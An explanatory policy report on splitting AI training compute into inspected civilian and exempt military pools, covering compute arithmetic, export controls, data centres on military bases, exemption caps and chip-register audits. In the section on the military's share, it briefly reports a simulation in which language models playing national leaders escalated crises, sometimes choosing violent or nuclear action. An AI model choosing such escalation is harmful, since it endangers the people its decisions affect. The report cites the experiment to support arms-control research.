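# Dividing AI training compute between civilian and military use, and detecting when the division is reversed

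## What it means to divide training compute

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers have drafted several international agreements under which outside inspectors would monitor those chips, much as nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment plants, so that no state or company could secretly build a dangerous model. Armies and intelligence services also use AI and are unlikely to open that work to foreigners. One way around this is to split a country's chips into a monitored pool and an exempt pool, which is usually military. Inspectors may check where the monitored chips are and what they do, but they check the exempt chips far less or not at all. Dividing training compute means assigning chips, or hours of their working time, to each pool and keeping to that assignment. As of December 2026, no international agreement in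 force makes such a division.

### Chips, data centres and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives the H100's speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second, or about 10^15.

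Data centres hold thousands of these chips, along with the cabling that links them and the equipment that powers and cools them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, says a site that draws 10 megawatts can hold roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by the research group Epoch AI.

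The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using data until the model performs well. A long first phase, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities, and shorter post-training phases refine it. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks while its parameters stay fixed. A large training run connects thousands of chips for months, and they exchange data constantly. Inference needs much less traffic between chips, so small groups of chips can do it separately. But the same chip can do either job, and a verifier (the party that checks) who has found a data centre and counted its chips still does not know which job they are doing, or for whom.

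Monitoring chips makes more sense than monitoring code or data, mostly because nobody can copy a chip. An algorithm or a dataset fits on a drive and can be in another country within minutes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, adds that large-scale computing leaves physical traces and can be measured by outsiders, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The rest of the supply chain is nearly as concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspecting the finished model is a poor substitute because, in the Board's judgement, the methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything to another party.

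Compute is an imperfect proxy for the capabilities that governments worry about. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If that rate holds, an exempt pool too small to matter when the parties signed could matter a good deal two years later, when the same chips do the work of nine times as many. Small models are also hard to limit by counting chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists limits on military models among the rules that states might want to verify, but warns that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military uses. Its methods address activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Dividing training compute is therefore suited to limiting the largest models, and would do little about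 a targeting program that an army trains on a few dozen chips.

### The size of a training run

Four quantities fix how much computation a training run involves:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is how fast the chip could compute if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. In large runs, utilisation is always well below 100% because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

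At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^19, FLOP per second. They need about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP. These chips make up about 0.5% of the world stock that Epoch AI counted.

Because the formula is a product, an operator (the party that runs the chips) can trade one quantity for another. A fifth of the chips, running for five times as long, reach the same 10^26 FLOP in 146 days. People who work on verification often count chip-hours because the run takes about 70 million of them in either case. A count of chips alone is not enough, since exempting a pool of 20,000 chips for five months is a much larger concession than exempting it for a week.

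Even a small share of a large fleet can do a lot of training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass the upper limit in about seven hours. The largest group of chips that their draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100-equivalents, would need five years to reach that limit at 40% utilisation.

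Two of the terms, utilisation and peak speed, are open to dispute. If a verifier knows the number of chips and the number of days, but can place utilisation only between 30% and 50%, the run in the example could have used anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. Peak speed depends on the number format, since many chips work faster with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues therefore count either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

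### By building, by chip or by the clock

The simplest way to divide training compute is by whole sites, with inspectors allowed into civilian data centres but not military ones. The boundary is physical and easy to see. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which suits this arrangement. But a defence ministry whose needs vary must either hold a whole data centre of expensive chips for peak demand or ask for another one when demand peaks. Dividing by site also doesn't limit what the military can do in its exempt data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one. Several exempt sites,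 each too small to cause concern alone, could then carry out a large training run together.

A finer division splits a single site, with some halls or racks in the monitored pool and others exempt. Sharing power, cooling and staff saves money, but only cabling and software then separate the pools. The verifier needs to know which pool each chip belongs to and that the two pools are not working together. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical barrier that might help, which gives groups of, say, 128 chips fast links among themselves but only slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text of a model's answers but not the data needed for training across groups. They propose this to stop chips from joining a large training run, but it could plausibly also keep monitored and exempt chips from working together. An exempt pool that the military wants to use for training would still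 need fast links among all its chips.

The same chips can also serve both pools at different times, civilian for most of the month and military for the rest. This keeps all the hardware in use, but it is by far the hardest division to check, because nothing in the building moves when the chips switch between uses. The verifier has to rely on records. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier test the register, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Exempt hours are deliberately left blank in this register. If the operator of the 100,000 chips may leave a tenth of each month blank, those hours allow about 10^25 FLOP of computation, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty.

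The value of any of these divisions depends on what the parties want to know. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of tamper-resistant processors that would report on or restrict the AI chips beside them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish two aims. One is assurance that a particular actor does not misuse particular chips, which does not depend on stockpiles elsewhere. The other is assurance that everybody keeps to a norm, which an uncounted stockpile would defeat. They expect most real policies to need at least some of the second kind. A government that had checked every chip in its rival's civilian data centres would still know very little about how many chips the rival had in total.

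### Moving capacity between the pools

Any division of training compute will change before long. Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 chips in the monitored pool and declares that the defence ministry will now use 20,000 of them. This announced move into the exempt pool is called a withdrawal. Eight months later the ministry has finished, and the company takes the chips back for its ordinary customers, again under monitoring, which is called reclaiming. An agreement could permit both.

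A reversal breaks the declared division. It may be open, as when a government tells inspectors to leave and puts a civilian data centre to military use. It may also be secret, in either direction. A company might do weapons work on chips it still declares as civilian, or it might use exempt chips to train its next commercial model outside the limits that apply to everyone else. The second possibility complicates reclaiming exempt chips for civilian use, because a model is a file and the company can bring back any it trained on them.

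Governments, cloud providers and developers can all start such a move. A government may need capacity in a crisis or suspect that its rival is hiding some. It may also dislike being monitored. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal strategic information. A developer is more likely to be thinking of its competitors, and Baker and colleagues observe that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to give security risks a lower priority. The cloud provider owns the chips and wants to keep them in use. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 20,000 chips in the example cost over $600 million, so a provider has a strong reason to reclaim them when the ministry's work slackens.

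The Board would also have the provider act as a checkpoint. Under its proposed reporting system, developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and providers would confirm the notification before granting access to the chips. This works when the developer is the one tempted to cheat, but much less well when the provider's own government has asked for the chips, because the party that must prove compliance with an international agreement may be the state itself, with the companies on its territory acting under its orders.

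Existing proposals offer little guidance on how chips could lawfully leave monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. They presume that the parties will deny any transfer of chips out of the regime. In their scheme, new chips go into monitored facilities, as do hidden chips once they are found, and chips can leave only through a violation. A military exemption large enough to be useful contradicts their starting principle. Its designers would have to add rules for moving chips out of monitoring and back in.

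### What exists today

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have agreed on much less than this. At a summit in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. When the two leaders met again that month, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times'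 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That commitment covers who orders an operation and does not limit the chips used for the AI systems that advise them.

Governments already control access to chips, but by customer rather than by use. In the same month, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that such export bans block harmless uses as well as the military ones they target, and that governments might be able to replace some of the bans if they could reliably check what exported chips are used for. This is perhaps the strongest commercial argument for learning to separate civilian from military use.

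Other recent initiatives do not address the question either. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Neither the United States nor China signed the call (The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*). Six American AI companies signed an accord at the White House that month, but it has no legal force (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*).

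The work so far consists of proposals, treaty drafts and laboratory tests. The idea of declaring chips is a few years old. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketched a treaty under which states would report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and keep the most powerful ones in a short list of permitted places. Later designs are far more detailed, but their authors acknowledge that much remains to be built. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Chinese and Western researchers published together in late November, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further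 research and testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board surveyed experts on verification hardware that rival states could trust, and they disagreed widely. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought such hardware was impossible.

Harack and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They also assume that militaries will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to govern even that, so they look for checks that would prove compliance without exposing the secrets. If such checks worked, there would be less reason to have an exempt pool. Political agreement may take longer than developing the checks. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version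 of an article for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now that Washington and Beijing will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

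## Drawing the line between civilian and military compute

An agreement that exempts military chips needs a test to decide which chips are military. The test could be based on who owns the chips, where they are located, who uses them, what work they do, or what the finished model is for. Governments already apply versions of these tests in export controls, land leases and AI law, but did not design them for a compute treaty.

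### What a chip's activity can reveal

A verifier who measures a data centre's power draw and network traffic can estimate how much computation it does and may be able to tell training from inference, but can't tell from these measurements what the work is for. Scher and Thiergart expect even this limited analysis to be difficult when a well-resourced state wants to mislead the verifier, although temporary access to the operator's code would help.

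A general-purpose model uses the same arithmetic for every task. A hospital summarising patient records and an army staff summarising intercepted messages may run the same model on the same kind of chip. In both cases the chip multiplies the model's parameters by numbers that represent words, and only the words differ. Even reading the words would not always show whether the use is civilian or military, since a request for the fastest route to a town could be for delivering vaccines or ammunition. Aarne and Petrie, who would rely on tamper-resistant processors for many other purposes, doubt that a chip could establish whether it is steering a drone, much less whether the drone is "dropping packages or bombs". Pre-training offers even less evidence of the model's eventual use, because the developer may not yet know who will use it.

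Nuclear inspectors had an easier problem than distinguishing civilian from military compute. A Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

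Civilian and military uses cannot be separated for AI models, because a model can pass from a civilian to a military user as a copied file. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) counts the inseparability of the two uses among the features that make AI harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took a similar view in 2024 when it called AI "a quintessential dual-use technology". The argument is weaker for chips, because at any given time a chip is in one building and works for particular customers, and a verifier has some hope of checking both.

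An agreement can therefore divide chips by facts of this kind rather than by purpose. But this determines only whose computing the inspectors see. It does not keep civilian AI out of the military, because a defence ministry can buy a model trained on monitored chips as soon as it is trained.

### Owners and customers

Ownership is the easiest of these facts to check, since companies have to register and chips come with invoices. US export controls have long relied on it. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance in May. This test doesn't cover renting, so Chinese companies could use the same chips in data centres owned by others in third countries. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress this was "a real tool to sidestep" the controls,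 according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A defence ministry could also own no chips and rent all its capacity from a commercial cloud in its own country.

The US government responded by looking at customers as well. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), and linked data centres count as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so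 the threshold is about 760 chips, close to the 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Two features of the rule would be useful in a compute agreement. First, it covers changes of use, so chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their operator starts serving restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Second, it covers training done for these companies as well as chips they rent themselves. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is needed even when someone else uses the chips to train models for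 them. Operators who already serve these companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule may still change, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule and is taking comments until 19 January. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not define "remote access". It also points out that BIS may lack the legal authority for the rule, having earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations.

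The United States introduced its chip controls in 2022 to slow China's military modernisation (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*), but the November rule uses nationality as a proxy for military purpose, so it treats a Chinese carmaker and a Chinese missile designer alike. This may serve a country that wants to hold back a rival, but it does not help in an agreement between the two, where each side must separate military from civilian customers within its own borders.

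An earlier American scheme did test for military ties. BIS planned to approve trusted data-centre operators abroad as "validated end users", who could then import chips without a licence for each shipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* set the conditions. An operator, its parent companies and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to military or military-intelligence end users, including joint research agreements. BIS also made operators responsible for keeping the chips from supporting military and intelligence bodies in the embargoed countries, and any others it named as a security risk.

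These conditions were still in the code in late August 2026, but the November rule removed them with the rest of the authorisation, according to Holland & Knight. They came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, so there is little practical experience with them. A more limited condition appeared in January 2026, when BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The Federal Register text makes a licence depend on compliance with the controls on military users and uses, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who logs in remotely.

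The "no ties" condition separates civilian from military compute by company. Inspectors would not have to classify each contract, but no cloud provider could serve both civilian and military customers, so the military would need its own providers. Separating compute by contract would let providers serve both, but somebody would have to check every customer.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses how well such checks would work, focusing on methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. An exporter can establish who a customer is by collecting ownership records and a signed statement that the chips will not serve a military, then comparing the names with government lists of restricted parties. Independent auditors can review whether the exporter did this properly. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as moderately effective, but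 the first only screens customers before a sale and cannot track what happens later.

Checking what the customer does with the chips is harder. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business, and expect sophisticated actors to defeat this check. They rate audits of how much capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer as moderately effective. They give high ratings only to methods that establish where a chip is. All of these checks also depend on an honest government looking for dishonest buyers. Under a treaty, the suspected customer may be the government itself, and most of the records would come from companies that answer to it.

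### Commercial data centres on military bases

Dividing compute by site works only if civilian and military sites are separate, and in the United States they are becoming less separate. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease land for AI data centres at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. The companies would finance, own and run the buildings, mainly for commercial customers, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. Each project should reach at least 100 megawatts. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, that is enough for about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

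In April 2026 the Air Force offered about 4,700 more acres at three installations in Alaska (Jamison 2026, *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*). The Army has conditionally chosen developers for Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and expects the first of these sites to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*). In November the Army offered 25-year leases at nine more bases, with proposals due in January (Cook 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). This brings the total for the two services to 19 installations.

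If chips are classified by whether they sit inside the boundary of a base, all these data centres are exempt, along with whatever their commercial tenants train there. Classifying chips by the lease would make the data centres civilian, but inspectors may have to cross a military base to reach them. The Air Force hopes to avoid a similar difficulty for tenants' staff by moving the fence so that the site has a separate entrance. Where that is not feasible, staff will have to meet the base's security requirements, which would presumably be harder for a foreign inspector to meet than for tenants' staff.

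The use of these chips could also change without any visible sign. The Department of the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees military use of the data centres, and does not currently contemplate any, but it allows one of its units to buy capacity under a separate agreement. The U.S. Army, by contrast, expects its two projects to "enhance computational capability for the warfighter". Either service could sign a contract, without commandeering anything, and the chips could switch from civilian to military work the same day without leaving their racks.

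These leases conflict with Harack and colleagues' recommendation to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. The military branches want income or services in exchange for idle land, and the Air Force also wants first refusal on the data centre's dedicated power supply during a grid outage. A fence with a separate gate would partly meet both aims. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of a future agreement that treats all AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger they pose. The parties would then need a test other than location to distinguish civilian from military compute.

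### Workloads and finished models

The purpose of computing work can't be determined from the chips, but some kinds of work are narrow enough for a rule to single them out. The November export rule exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users based on their past behaviour. To qualify, a system must have no other function, and somebody must file a report on it with BIS. A general-purpose model could never meet the requirement of having no other function. Such exemptions can take harmless work out of dispute, but large general models, the contested part, remain in dispute.

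Most proposals draw the line for general models by limiting the FLOP in a training run. The validated end-user conditions also distinguished training from fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular task). They restricted where approved operators could train the most advanced models, but allowed them to fine-tune an existing one if this took no more than 25% of the original operations. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, the allowance is 2.5 × 10^25, or 25 times the ceiling in the treaty draft. A developer could adapt a civilian model for military work with far less compute.

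Gupta and Reddie object to any line based on the scale of computing. They note that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, running on small Nvidia modules about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither case involves frontier-scale computing. They argue that governments that count compute come to believe they have controlled military AI when they have controlled only its most compute-intensive form.

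These examples confirm that dividing compute would do little about small battlefield models, but they don't count against using it to limit the largest ones. Gupta and Reddie also point to strong Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-R1, trained on chips weak enough to comply with US export controls. Rules that cover only the fastest chips would miss this training, but an agreement that counted slower chips as fractions of an H100-equivalent would include it.

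Gupta and Reddie would instead judge the finished system. They consider an AI system weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. A model that can design new pathogens or write attacks on unknown software flaws would therefore count as weaponised whatever its developer intended. This is a reasonable way to decide which models are dangerous, but it works poorly for assigning chips to pools because the model can be judged only after the chips have trained it. A strong general model could also count as a weapon while hospitals were using it every day.

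EU law also classifies the finished system, but by its use. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, excludes AI systems that anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, markets, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own, covers systems that change use. If someone uses a military system for civilian work or policing, even temporarily, the Act applies and the user must ensure the system complies. A system marketed for both kinds of use comes under the Act from the start, although armed forces may still use it for excluded purposes. A civilian system that an army adopts falls outside the Act for that use.

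The Act comes closer than any other current law to a rule for moving between a regulated and an exempt category, but it would need substantial adaptation for compute. It applies to AI systems and models, not to the chips behind them. The recital also describes no declaration or inspection when a system moves in either direction, so a regulator relying on it would have to learn of the change from someone else.

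### How much the military may keep back

Once the parties have drawn the line, they must decide what the military may do on its side. They could allow it nothing and monitor every chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten's principle requires. Operators would then gain nothing by labelling their chips military, and the disputes about bases and contracts would matter much less. But each government would have to admit inspectors to its most secret computing sites, and some would refuse to sign.

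Fujimoto and Benz want arms control for military AI, which they define as systems that armed forces develop, operate or use. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases models chose violent or even nuclear action. Fujimoto and Benz also note that private companies lead AI development and already have partnerships with defence contractors. Restricting inspectors to military sites, which Fujimoto and Benz do not propose, would protect commercial secrets and focus scrutiny on weapons, but the inspectors would see a model only after a company had trained it and handed it over.

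A full exemption for the military would be much easier to negotiate, as the EU's exclusion suggests. Aarne and Petrie think that states may often be content to let their intelligence agencies find a rival's military AI facilities, in which case monitoring civilian chips might add little. They also warn that some dangerous military uses may not depend on any facility that is easy to detect. Civilian monitoring would then be useful because it could support a government's claim that its civilian chips are not doing such work. They suggest, for example, that processors on ordinary chips could block training on hazardous biological data, leaving that work to controlled facilities. But if the exempt pool had no limit, a government could avoid monitoring by moving any training run into it.

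A cap on the exempt pool would limit how much compute a state could move into it. Aarne and Petrie discuss ceilings on the total data-centre compute that a state deploys, and judge that tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to enforce them, without special hardware. The parties could set a similar ceiling for the exempt pool alone if they could tell which chips were in it. It would be hard to choose the number. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. To keep the pool from exceeding 10^24 FLOP in a year, the parties would have to limit it to about 80 chips, which is far too few for a large military. A pool of 20,000 chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 250 times that amount.

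A cap that a defence ministry would accept therefore cannot enforce a low limit on training runs, though it can stop the military from outgrowing the civilian developers that inspectors monitor. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the cap would also have to fall by two-thirds annually just to hold the pool's capabilities steady. Rivals would have to agree on their relative shares as well, and Aarne and Petrie expect any negotiation over an acceptable balance of power to be difficult.

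The remaining option is to let the military keep its facility closed but require it to prove a few simple statements about what happens inside. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biological laboratory that needs powerful chips to analyse dangerous data and wants to assure outsiders that it is not training a powerful model on that data, without revealing what it is studying. Tamper-resistant processors beside the chips could confirm this, as long as other measures kept the data from leaving the building for processing elsewhere. A military site might prove in the same way that it runs no AI workloads, or only small ones.

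Such statements concern only the scale and type of work, which chips can reveal, unlike its purpose. This makes the option the most attractive of the four on paper, but it is also the least ready, because it depends on hardware that both sides trust and nobody has built yet. It covers only facilities that the other side knows about. And if the processors can report work but not restrict it, the military can stop reporting at any time. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still hold if both sides want the assurance and each can respond to the other's refusal by refusing too. In the meantime, a cap would give some protection, because a state that broke its word could do only what its exempt chips allowed.

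## Counting the chips in each pool

A cap on the exempt pool means little until both sides agree how many chips there were to begin with. Every later total builds on the first one:

chips now = chips at the start + chips added − chips removed

If a government leaves 5,000 chips out of its first declaration, every later total will be 5,000 too low, and the government can use those chips for anything without changing the figures. The same problem arises at a single data centre. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors need a record of which chips should be there to confirm that the right ones are present.

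Baker and colleagues want declarations to be both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if every listed chip exists and is where the operator says it is, which inspectors can check by visiting. It is complete if it leaves no chips out, which is much harder to establish. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, learned this after missing Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency missed it partly because its early inspections concentrated on individual facilities.

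### What sales records show

Researchers can make a first estimate without any government's help. Epoch AI uses each chipmaker's revenue and prices to estimate how many chips that company has sold, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total, so the 20.2 million are evidently also H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.

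Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese companies own 1.12 million, and smaller known companies and unknown owners own the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of that remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15% of the total. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the company that owns them, even if an AI developer uses them all. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the chips may not be in use until months later.

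The totals are uncertain as well. Epoch AI estimates that Google's self-designed chips, called TPUs, amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a subtraction error that had led it to count Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, inflating the world total by about a million. Although nobody had been trying to hide anything, the error was as large as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unexplained.

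Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Comparing the trade records of the exporting and importing countries can expose some of this smuggling. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch suggests that around $3 billion of chips were diverted, but it doesn't show which chips or where they are now.

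Any count also goes out of date quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them to equal 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second-quarter figure, according to Epoch AI. Those shipments alone account for about a tenth of the 20.2 million total.

### From an estimate to a register

A treaty could replace these estimates with declarations. Scher and colleagues propose giving each state 120 days to submit a register of every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days.

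To compile such a register, states would need what Aarne and Petrie call a census of existing chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registries. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census could fairly easily cover a very high share of chips, because a few multinational companies own most of them and keep them in a limited number of large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a census could prove that no secret government data centres exist, since a government may be able to make companies falsify their records.

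Foreign sales records offer a partial check on chip declarations. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, so inspectors could compare a buyer's declaration with the seller's records. This works best when the buyer and seller answer to different governments, which is becoming less common in China because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power.

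The census would start with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues propose placing inspectors at every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, at those above 1,000 by day 10, and at those above 100 by day 100. The smallest sites would take up to two years, which appears inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in their own draft. Most chips are in a few very large facilities, so the register would cover most of the chips long before it covered most of the sites. As they acknowledge, working in stages gives a state more time to hide chips.

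They would also consolidate chips into fewer places, so that inspectors have fewer sites to watch. Large data centres would stay where they are and receive cameras and other monitoring equipment. Groups of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger declared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Armed forces may object, because a military that spreads its chips over dozens of bases to protect them from attack would have to gather them in a few places or accept a counting post at each base.

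New chips are easier to count because few factories can make them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this system would be enough to keep new chips from escaping for now, although a secret factory may become feasible if much smaller or simpler chips become important.

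Tracking production would gradually make up for a poor starting count. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so chips tracked since they were made would replace the older ones, whose number is uncertain. Until then, the register would be least reliable for the older chips.

### Checking the register

Inspectors do not need to see every chip. They can draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If they inspect a share *p* of the chips, any one missing chip escapes the draw with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* missing chips escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is:

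1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors check 1% of the chips, they have about a 99% chance of discovering that 500 are missing, but only about a 40% chance if 50 are missing. To have a 95% chance of detecting the smaller loss in one round, they would have to check almost 6% of the chips, or nearly 6,000 in a pool of 100,000. They could also repeat the 1% check every month with a new random sample, which would give them the same 95% chance after six months, provided the 50 chips were still missing.

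Repeated checks work because a small number of stolen chips would take a long time to complete a large training run. At 40% utilisation, 50 H100s need about 19 months to perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty, and 500 need about two months. Monthly checks would probably expose either theft before the chips reached that ceiling, unless the thief combined them with others elsewhere.

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict the draw and that inspectors can tell whether they are looking at the right chip. The second assumption can fail. According to a 2026 US indictment, men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then switching the chip on and having it prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

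Owners could also send chips to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a few named chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. They expect little disruption, citing a study of 1,056 chips in which the operator already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But checking 1% of chips every month would remove 12% a year, over 25 times as many. Return requests are therefore better suited to small samples than to the monthly checks described above.

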